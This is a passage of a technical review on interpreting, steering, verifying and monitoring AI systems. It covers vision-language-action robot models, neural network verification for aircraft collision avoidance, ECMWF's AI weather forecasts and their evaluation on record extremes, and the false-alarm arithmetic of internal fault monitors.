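Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, also trained their SAEs on averages. But they steered by adding a feature's direction to the original hidden states, which preserves the differences between positions. The pooling failure therefore doesn't undermine their steering results, though their SAEs may have missed features that matter only at certain positions.

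They wanted to know whether a feature represents a reusable skill or a particular training recording. A general feature switches on briefly at the same kind of event in many recordings, such as every grasp. A memorised feature stays on through most of one recording, or of a few from the same scene. The researchers labelled 15 features of each kind by hand and fitted a classifier. For LIBERO it is

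$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,o+1.80\,c+0.52\,a-0.36\,r),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $o$ is how often the feature switches on per episode, $c$ the share of episodes in which it is active, $a$ its average activation and $r$ the relative length of time it stays on.

The classifier labelled 2.6% of features as general across four layers of π0.5's language model when the model was fine-tuned on LIBERO, and 10.8% when it was fine-tuned on DROID, a large and varied set of recordings from real robots. For OpenVLA, it labelled 0.45% of features as general. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse training data produce more general features.

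Each dataset had its own classifier, which weakens the comparison between LIBERO and DROID. For example, a feature might switch on once per episode, be active in half the episodes, and have an average activation of 1 and a relative length of 0.2. The LIBERO formula would give it a probability of 0.28 and the DROID formula 0.57, so it would count as memorised in one model and general in the other. Swann and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature with a general meaning can still be labelled "memorised" because the relevant situation is rare in the data.

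They steered two general features in layer 5 of the language model, on three simulated tasks each. One is normally active when the gripper is above an object, ready to grasp it. Strengthening this feature made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. The other is normally active while the arm carries an object to its destination. Strengthening it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one run the arm pushed the basket aside. Both effects passed through the action expert and matched the features' apparent meanings.

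The study gives examples of the steering but no success rates, so readers can't tell how often it works. Swann and colleagues report that many features with clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies their measures to more models and divides general features into those that describe the present situation and those that predict what comes next.

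### The smallest change that keeps a quantity in range

Buurmeijer and colleagues start from a quantity that the user wants to control. Their observer is a linear probe on the average hidden state $x$, with $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$. If the reading exceeds a chosen maximum $\xi_{\max}$, the controller adds

$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

to the hidden state at every position, and it does the same for a minimum. If the reading is already in range, it does nothing. For $W=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $x=(2,1)$, the reading is 10. With a maximum of 5, the controller adds (−0.6, −0.8), which gives the state (1.4, 0.2) and a reading of exactly 5. No shorter change would be enough.

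This guarantees only the observer's reading. A probe can track a quantity that doesn't affect the output, as in the two-entry model in the opening section, so the researchers had to test what the robot did. Their observers recovered the arm's position well in four VLA models ($R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00), which is less surprising for the models that receive that position as an input. Upcoming movements were harder to recover, especially on recordings from real robots.

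In closed-loop tests with π0.5, the researchers compared the controller with two alternatives, rewriting the instructions and using the method of Häon and colleagues. The table shows how often the robot behaved as preferred. They ran the wine-bottle test 100 times in simulation and each of the other tests 50 times on a physical arm.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Rewritten instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Observer and controller |
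|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The arm grasped the mug in every run, with or without steering. It also always successfully handled whichever object it chose for the blender or oven, but the researchers did not test whether it could complete the whole task. They fitted the observers on the unmodified robot's runs of the same tasks, so the perfect scores don't show that an observer for bananas and forks would work in another kitchen.

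In simulation, the researchers also tried to make the arm lift an object either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm. The controller greatly increased compliance with these limits while task success stayed high. Generating up to 100 candidate movement sequences and choosing one within the limit complied less than 10% of the time. Directly clipping the commanded movements also worked well, so a height limit doesn't require access to hidden states. An observer is more useful for a choice between objects, which can't be specified as a simple limit on movement.

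All these changes act on the language model, and Buurmeijer and colleagues leave control of the action expert to future work. Their results show that the expert responds to changes in what it receives from the language model, at least for height, grasp and choice of object. The intervention increased computing time by only about 1%.

### Steering inside the denoising module

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steered the layers that produce a robot's movements. A world action model uses a video generator to predict both the robot's movements and what the scene will look like. It often fails when the camera or gripper starts in an unfamiliar position, or when the image is noisy. The researchers recorded how each disturbance changes the hidden states in the denoising layers, then steered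 the states back towards their undisturbed values.

The controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues corrects the whole excess at a chosen layer. Hong and colleagues plan the corrections across all layers of a denoising step together, by minimising

$$\sum_l\left(\delta z_l^\top Q_l\,\delta z_l+\delta u_l^\top R_l\,\delta u_l\right)\quad\text{with}\quad \delta z_{l+1}=A_l\,\delta z_l+B_l\,\delta u_l.$$

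$\delta z_l$ is the remaining deviation at layer $l$, $\delta u_l$ is the correction, and $A_l$ and $B_l$ form a linear approximation of the next layer. $Q_l$ and $R_l$ set the penalties on deviations and corrections, and the sum also includes the deviation after the last layer. With a single correction, a deviation of 2 and equal penalty weights, the best correction is −1, which removes half the deviation. Limiting the correction in this way reduces the risk of pushing hidden states too far.

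The table gives average task success in simulation under each disturbance. The fixed direction is ordinary steering, with the same change every time.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed direction | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
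| DiT4DiT, gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The gains under image noise are large for Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, and the simpler method did better for Cosmos-Policy. Optimal control's gains for Cosmos-Policy under the other two disturbances are a little over twice their statistical uncertainty. As the researchers had predicted, LingBot-VA did not clearly benefit, because its disturbed and undisturbed hidden states were hard to separate with a flat boundary.

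The Cosmos-Policy results also come from favourable tasks. Hong and colleagues had grouped tasks in which a disturbance affected the hidden states in similar ways, and they found no direction that worked for every task. Their method also needs examples of the disturbance in advance. Buurmeijer and colleagues also need labelled examples, but they tested their controller on a physical robot and measured whether it enforced a user's preference, so the success rates can't be compared to determine which controller is better.

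### Whether the arm follows its instructions

A robot can complete a task without using its instruction if the scene allows only one sensible action. Grant and colleagues tested this by giving the robot model π0.5 an empty instruction. On ten long LIBERO tasks, its success rate fell from 86.4% to 56.6%, so the images alone were often sufficient. When they told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

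Wulff and Cangelosi used recordings of the same ten tasks to find out where instructions affect the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instruction in five ways at 10,000 recorded moments:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that is not in the scene
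- deleting the instruction

They then restored the hidden states from the correct instruction one layer at a time and measured how the error against the recorded movement changed. They used attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate described for the driving planner GTRS, for most layers and checked selected layers with exact patching.

Both models reacted most strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions. Naming an absent object had little effect, in GR00T about as little as using a synonym. GR00T's action module has 32 layers, and only every fourth one, starting with layer 0, reads the text. The effects were concentrated in layers 0 to 10, and those of reversed directions peaked at layers 3, 5 and 7. In π0.5, whose expert can read the text at every layer, the effects appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12.

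The map for GR00T is more reliable than the one for π0.5. Its estimated effects correlated closely with those from exact patching (0.95), while π0.5's barely did (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate had the wrong sign. Among the layers tested, exact patching still found the strongest effects in π0.5's early layers.

The sign of the effects is also hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, a negative value means restoring the correct instruction reduced the error, as one would expect. But Wulff and Cangelosi treat negative values in late layers as an anomaly and suggest the model may be compensating for the altered instruction. They also compared every prediction with the original recording, so a model that correctly turned right when told "right" would be marked wrong if the recorded arm had turned left. The study shows that the instruction affects the movement, but not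 that the model understands the instruction.

Grant and colleagues gave a robot running π0.5 an empty instruction, but copied in the language model's hidden states from a run with the correct instruction. Their closed-loop results suggest that the goal is set before computation reaches the action expert. The table shows task success over 50 runs per group.

| Group of LIBERO tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Empty instruction with copied states |
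|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | 90% | 6% | 80% |
| Different objects | 92% | 22% | 70% |
| Different positions | 88% | 62% | 78% |

The copied states include information from both the camera images and the instruction, so this test alone can't separate their effects. Editing only the positions of the instruction also restored the choice of goal in four of the five models, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. The layers that Wulff and Cangelosi identified may therefore be where the action module reads a choice the language model has already made.

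## Small controllers whose behaviour can be proved

Some controllers are thousands of times smaller than the robot models in the last section, so researchers can study them in two more ways. They can approximate such a controller with formulas short enough to read, as a recent study of a simulated running robot did. They can also use a program called a verifier to prove that the controller's output stays within set limits for every input in a given range. The standard test for verifiers since 2017 has been a set of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions.

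### Ten phases of a running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot whose task is to run forward as fast as possible. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) trained a controller for it, called a policy, by trial and error with a reward. The policy receives 17 numbers, such as the height of the body and the angles and speeds of the joints, and outputs six torques, one for each powered joint. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 72,000 weights.

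Running is repetitive, so the researchers looked for phases:

1. They recorded 5,000 states of the robot from five runs.
2. They placed the states on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states close together.
3. They grouped nearby states into $K$ clusters, for every $K$ from 2 to 20.
4. They chose the $K$ that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one, which means the lowest value of
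$$H_c=-\sum_i p(i)\sum_j p(j\mid i)\log p(j\mid i).$$

$p(i)$ is the share of states in cluster $i$, and $p(j\mid i)$ is how often cluster $j$ follows cluster $i$. A cluster with only one possible successor adds nothing to $H_c$.

The lowest value was at ten clusters. In phase 0 the robot is in the air, in phase 1 its front leg lands, and by phase 5 it is rising again. Nine of the ten phases each had one successor that followed more than 70% of the time. The exception was phase 5, which led back to phase 0 in 276 of 546 cases and to phase 6 in 244. Phases 6 to 9 are a detour in which the robot leans further back, lands on its rear leg or both legs, and jumps again.

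Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy "internally acquires" this structure, but they clustered the robot's body states, not the network's hidden states. The policy has no memory and computes each torque from the current 17 numbers, so the phases describe the motion of the body under its control. Almost anything that runs would show phases of this kind. They also chose $K$ in a way that favoured predictable sequences.

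### Explaining a policy by an approximation

For each phase, the researchers fitted a simple model to the policy's torques:

$$a = b+\sum_i f_i(s_i).$$

Each torque $a$ is a constant $b$ plus a contribution $f_i(s_i)$ from each of the 17 inputs $s_i$, and a reader can plot each $f_i$ as a curve. In phase 0, for example, the body's height and vertical speed contribute strongly, which makes sense for a robot about to land.

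The fit explained 90% of the torque variance in phase 5 but only 61% in phase 1, when the front leg hits the ground. Yasui and colleagues attribute the poor fit to sudden impact forces, and argue that an explanation needs to capture which inputs matter, not the exact torques.

That argument is risky, because a sum of separate curves can miss an input completely. Suppose a torque equals the body's angle times its rate of rotation, and each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average torque is then zero at either angle and at either rate, so the best-fitting curves are flat even though the torque depends entirely on both inputs. A stricter test would let the ten fitted models control the robot in place of the policy. The researchers did not try this, so nobody knows whether the approximation can do so at all.

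To explain the branch after phase 5, they fitted separate models to the states that led to phase 0 and those that led to phase 6. The body's rate of rotation contributed more to the torques in the second group, and they interpret this as the policy's rule for selecting the next phase. But the same policy controls the robot in both groups, so the difference may only reflect faster or more varied rotation in the second. The researchers also suggest that the detour happens when the robot fails to get back to phase 0, which seems more like a stumble than the result of such a rule. Changing only the rate of rotation in the simulator at the start of phase 5 would show whether it determines which phase follows.

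### Replacing a table with 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the system's developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

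Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

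Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs are continuous, so no number of tests can cover them all. A provable property instead specifies a range $X$ for the inputs and a condition on the outputs. One property says that if the other aircraft is directly ahead, within certain ranges of distance, heading and speed, the network never reports "clear of conflict":

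$$\text{for every } x\in X:\quad y_{\text{clear}}(x) > \min_k y_k(x).$$

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ that breaks the condition. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

### Bounds and cases

The simplest proofs use interval bounds. The ACAS Xu networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one such unit,

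$$h=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad y=3h+0.5,$$

and let $x$ be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, $h$ lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0.5 and 3.5. Three lines of arithmetic have proved that $y$ never exceeds 3.5 for any of infinitely many inputs.

Intervals become too wide when the same input affects the output by more than one route. Suppose the output is $y=3h-2x+0.5$. The term $3h$ ranges from 0 to 3 and $-2x$ from −2 to 0, so the interval for $y$ is −1.5 to 3.5. Reaching 3.5 would require $h=1$ and $x=0$, which is impossible because $h$ is 1 only when $x$ is 1.

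To get a tighter bound, the verifier splits the ReLU unit into its two cases:

- If $x\le 0.5$, then $h=0$ and $y=0.5-2x$, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
- If $x\ge 0.5$, then $h=2x-1$ and $y=4x-2.5$, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

The true maximum is therefore 1.5. The verifier can now prove that $y$ stays below 2, which the intervals alone could not establish.

Within each case the network is linear, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. But the number of cases can double with each added unit. Two units give up to four cases, ten give up to 1,024, and the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network give up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network.

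In practice, verifiers can skip most of the cases. Bounds often show that a unit is always on or always off within the range, and each split tightens the bounds on other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled the rest. Even so, their program took an average of 2.7 hours per network to check one property on 41 of 45 networks, and it reached no answer on the other four.

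### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A deliberately simple tool that computes bounds but never splits settled only 92.

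α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*. It computes bounds on graphics processors and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. In the main part of the competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Weights | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
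| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Each proof for VGG-16 covers only small changes to the pixels of one image, while an ACAS Xu property can cover a large region of possible encounters. The type of network matters too, because transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and splitting ReLU units doesn't make those products linear. The transformers in the table are tiny, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their cases undecided. The part of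 the robot model π0.5 that produces movements has about 4,000 times as many weights as those transformers.

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong too. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but a false proof would be hard to detect there because the benchmark's organisers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none and came second.

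Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with limited precision, so a result very close to a limit can depend on which software runs the network. In the long term, the competition's organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Readable rules with a proven error

A proof and an interpretation provide different kinds of knowledge. The bound of 3.5 in the first example covers every $x$ from 0 to 1, but doesn't show that the output stays flat until $x=0.5$ and then rises. That description is an interpretation, but someone who inferred it from a few test inputs couldn't rule out a spike between them. Similarly, the 139 proofs for ACAS Xu don't explain how the networks weigh distance against speed. The fitted curves for HalfCheetah suggest which inputs matter, but they can't rule out a state in which the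 policy behaves quite differently.

The taxiing controller in the table shows how to combine the two. Researchers had approximated this controller, which guides an aircraft along a taxiway, with a set of linear formulas, each for one region of inputs. The verifier then checked whether the network always stays within a fixed band around the formula:

$$Ax+b+U_{\text{low}}\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\; Ax+b+U_{\text{high}}.$$

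Here $f$ is the network, $Ax+b$ is the formula, and the two $U$ terms set the edges of the band. In 59 of 60 cases it does. An engineer can therefore reason with the formula and know the largest possible error, which an average measure such as variance explained does not provide.

The same check could improve the HalfCheetah study. A verifier would look for the largest difference between the policy and the fitted curves within each phase. The policy has fewer weights than the taxiing controller, but it has 17 inputs instead of four, so the proofs might be much harder. The band would probably have to be wide for the landing phase.

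### The right property and the right surroundings

Critics object that a proof is only as good as the property it proves and the model of the world it assumes. One badly chosen property for ACAS Xu required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks, but later concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. This property presumably accounts for at least 35 of the 47 counterexamples in the 2026 competition. A counterexample to another property exposed a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the original table.

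Even a complete set of such proofs would not establish that the aircraft avoid each other, because the properties concern the advice for a given set of sensor readings. Whether following the advice prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft move and whether the readings are right. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

The proofs for the small drone do include its movement. They use a function $V$ that measures how far the drone is from its target state, and the verifier checks that $V$ falls at every step. But the proofs model the movement with a small neural network, trained to approximate a drone that moves in only two dimensions.

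A simpler controller shows how much a proof can depend on such a model. Let $x$ be the drone's position relative to its target and $u=-1.5x$ the correction. The model predicts that the next position is $x+u=-0.5x$, so $V=x^2$ falls by three quarters at every step from any starting point. If the real motor responds 40% more strongly than the model assumes, the next position is instead $x-2.1x=-1.1x$. The proof is still valid for the model, but the real drone swings further from its target at every step.

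For the taxiing aircraft, the model of the surroundings is an image generator. The controller uses a camera image, and proving its behaviour for every possible image would be infeasible. The researchers therefore connected the controller to a network that generates the view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for variation in the scene. The proofs cover every image that this network can generate within the stated ranges, but not real views that it can't generate, such as one with an unfamiliar vehicle on the taxiway.

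## What oversight of deployed systems checks and requires

No verifier can yet prove how a global weather model will behave, so weather centres check such models by comparing their forecasts with the weather that follows. They also keep a physics-based model running as an alternative. Nearly all of this oversight concerns outputs, as do most of the rules for medical devices, aircraft and automated cars. A monitor that reads hidden states could improve this oversight, but it would first have to meet standards that no study described so far has met.

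### How ECMWF checks its AI forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. It put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS (ECMWF, 2025). On 1 July 2025, it added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts that differ slightly and together give a range of possible outcomes.

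Plumridge and Haiden (2025) describe ECMWF's routine checks in *Machine learning for operational forecasters*. ECMWF measures the average size of the errors and whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. For heavy rain, it counts hits, misses and false alarms. It also measures how much detail the forecasts contain, because a blurred map can score well. In the AIFS, the energy of the winds starts to fall off for patterns smaller than about 1,000 km on day 1 and 2,000 km on day 10, compared with about 100 km in the IFS.

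Another check measures how much successive forecasts for the same day jump about. Suppose the forecasts for Friday's temperature, issued four, three, two and one days ahead, are 20, 22, 21 and 23 °C, and Friday turns out at 22 °C. The changes, including the last one from forecast to observed temperature, add up to 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 °C, although the first forecast was only 2 °C off. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, the AIFS is about 15% less jumpy than the IFS. That makes it easier to use but not necessarily more accurate, since successive forecasts can agree with each other and still be wrong.

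ECMWF publishes scorecards that compare the two systems. Its catalogue of severe events usually includes AIFS forecasts, according to ECMWF's *ML for forecasters 3*, and forecasters send in feedback on individual events. All these checks use the model's outputs.

Forecasters who distrust an AI forecast can turn to the physics-based IFS. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) states that the aim is to combine AI with physics-based modelling, not to replace it. The two forecasts are only partly independent, because the AIFS starts from the IFS's analysis, its estimate of the current weather, and an error in that analysis can spoil both. ECMWF also used to run GraphCast, Aurora, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet for comparison, but *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* reports that it has stopped.

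### Rain from a clear sky

ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists faults users should expect from the version that makes a single forecast. The model underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones, for example, and has sometimes predicted rain without cloud.

The most instructive fault on the list made the AIFS predict rain day after day under clear skies at certain grid points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. It didn't appear in every forecast, and when real rain fell, the false rain seemed to be added to it, which made the fault harder to detect. ECMWF traced the fault to an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain, which the model had learned because training gave soil moisture too much weight. The false rain disappeared after ECMWF cut that weight by a factor of 100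 and retrained the model.

This fault was in what the model had learned, but it was visible on ordinary maps of accumulated rainfall. Changing the soil moisture in the input and checking whether the predicted rain changed would have been enough to test the suspected link. An internal analysis might have helped on rainy days, when the output alone was not enough to tell false rain from real rain.

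A model's forecasts can also get worse when its input data change, even if the model itself does not. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that an update to the IFS changed the analysis from which the AIFS starts. In tests, this raised the existing AIFS's errors in near-ground air temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF trained the next version further on data from the new analysis, which removed the problem except for a small effect in the Arctic. The schedule in ECMWF's *50r1 AIFSv2 data seminar* (2026) allowed about a month of testing with a release candidate before both systems changed together on 12 May 2026.

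The new version also formed the large tropical circulation cells correctly, but Clare and colleagues note that this did not directly improve the verification scores. A centre that looked only at those scores would have missed the improvement.

### Can an AI model forecast a record?

Average scores also reveal little about how well models forecast rare extremes, for which warnings matter most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on weather beyond anything in their training data. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every value for the same place and calendar month in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring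 points.

The researchers compared the AI models with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the IFS. The AI models mostly had smaller errors over all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating. In KIT's *Press Release 040/2026* (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

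Critics replied that the three AI models are deterministic, giving one value for each place and time, and that training on squared error pulls this value towards the average outcome. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42 °C and a 90% chance of reaching 36 °C. The average is 36.6 °C. A model that predicts the average will never predict a record on such days, even if it computes the probabilities correctly.

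This explains why the AI models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES came closer on the days when records fell. Suppose HRES simply picked one of the two outcomes at random, with the right probabilities. On days that reached 42 °C, its forecasts would still average 36.6 °C, and its root-mean-square error would be

$$\sqrt{0.1\times 0^2+0.9\times 6^2}\approx 5.7\ {}^\circ\mathrm{C},$$

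slightly worse than the 5.4 °C error of the average. HRES must therefore have had better information about those days, or a tendency to predict extremes too readily. This inference is not in the papers. It fits one of Zhang and colleagues' results, that the advantage of HRES was largest at short lead times, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow and averaging matters least.

### How the score decides the winner

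Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, looked for the source of the disagreement. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the first study, is a co-author. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on records in 2022, using the same forecasts for every score. The table shows the results for heat, with lead times of one to ten days combined.

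| Model | Heat records missed | Predicted heat records that did not happen | Records predicted for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES misses the fewest records, but about two-thirds of the heat records it predicts never happen. HRES generally scored best when only days with broken records were counted, which leaves out those false alarms. It did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times on a score that covers all days and penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

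Overprediction can't fully explain HRES's advantage on record days, because HRES predicted about the right number of cold and wind records (0.95 and 0.99 for each one observed). Biegert and colleagues also found that the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes, and that most of the difference in scores came from how well the forecast values were calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They also compared the models at many warning thresholds, which allows for a model that is merely too cautious, and HRES still detected records better. But in their main tests they judged HRES against its own analysis and the AI models against ERA5, whereas Biegert and colleagues used the same analysis for every model.

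### Ensembles beyond the record

Ensembles largely avoid the problem, because they can give a record a 10% chance without predicting it outright. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the IFS ensemble on forecasts for land areas in 2022. It measures errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a record happens after a forecast of 30%, the score is $(0.3-1)^2=0.49$.

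For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% lower than that of the physics-based IFS ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Part of the IFS ensemble's disadvantage is easily fixed with a standard statistical correction, which reduced its misses to 9–16% but improved its Brier score by only 14%.

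The results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are judged against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. When judged against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the IFS did better at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against those measurements, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of the IFS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours.

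Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond a threshold. They raised that threshold step by step beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the IFS ensemble with the threshold at the old heat record, and 55–62% better with it two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes higher.

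That growing lead is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases went so far beyond the heat record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble also predicted such extremes about eight times too often, so the AI ensembles gained a lot by not raising false alarms. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record fell. When a record did fall, its full forecast was 3% worse than the IFS's.

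The results for wind were more mixed. Three of the AI ensembles beat the IFS at the old wind record, but the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, did 29% worse two days ahead. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for tropical cyclones. The model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's position better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds.

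The best current evidence therefore favours AI ensembles over the physics-based ensemble for record heat, at least in 2022, but it does not establish that AI models extrapolate well. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits beyond the training data, and Zhang and Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspect probabilistic models have similar limits.

Researchers on both sides relied only on outputs. Zhang and colleagues observed that the AI models behave as if their predictions had a soft upper limit at each place. Decoding GraphCast's hidden states layer by layer during a record heatwave might show whether the predicted temperature stops rising at a particular layer or is too low from the start, which the scores leave open.

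### What an internal monitor would need

ECMWF's descriptions of its checks mention no monitor that reads hidden states, and none of the interpretability studies described so far used one in a system in regular service. Buurmeijer and colleagues' observer came closest, running on a physical robot arm, but only in experiments. Companies may use such monitors without publishing them.

A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the fault. GraphCast's cyclone feature would be a poor candidate at present, because it is weak early in a storm and, as Liu and colleagues found, a different feature becomes the top cyclone feature when the sparse autoencoder is retrained. The signal must also provide information that the outputs don't. A feature that marks a cyclone is of little use if the forecast map already shows it.

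The monitor also needs a threshold with a known false alarm rate, and rare faults make this requirement severe. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 cases, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and misfires on 1% of normal cases. A million cases then contain 100 faults and 999,900 normal cases. The alarm catches 99 of the faults and misfires 9,999 times, so the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.98\%.$$

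For half of the alarms to be right, the alarm could misfire on only about one normal case in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would have to run about 30,000 independent normal cases without a false alarm. The AIFS makes four forecasts a day, so that would take about 20 years of live operation. Rerunning the model on past weather is much faster, though successive days are not independent.

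The 99% detection rate is harder to establish. It would require catching all of about 300 faults, and if one case in 10,000 has a fault, finding that many would take about three million cases. In practice, developers would have to create faults deliberately and hope that real ones look similar inside the model.

A second alarm can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it performs equally well and its errors are independent, both alarms fire on 98 of the 100 faults and misfire together 100 times, so about half of the joint alarms are right. Two probes on the same hidden state would probably misfire on the same inputs, so it would be better to pair a probe with a physical consistency check on the output.

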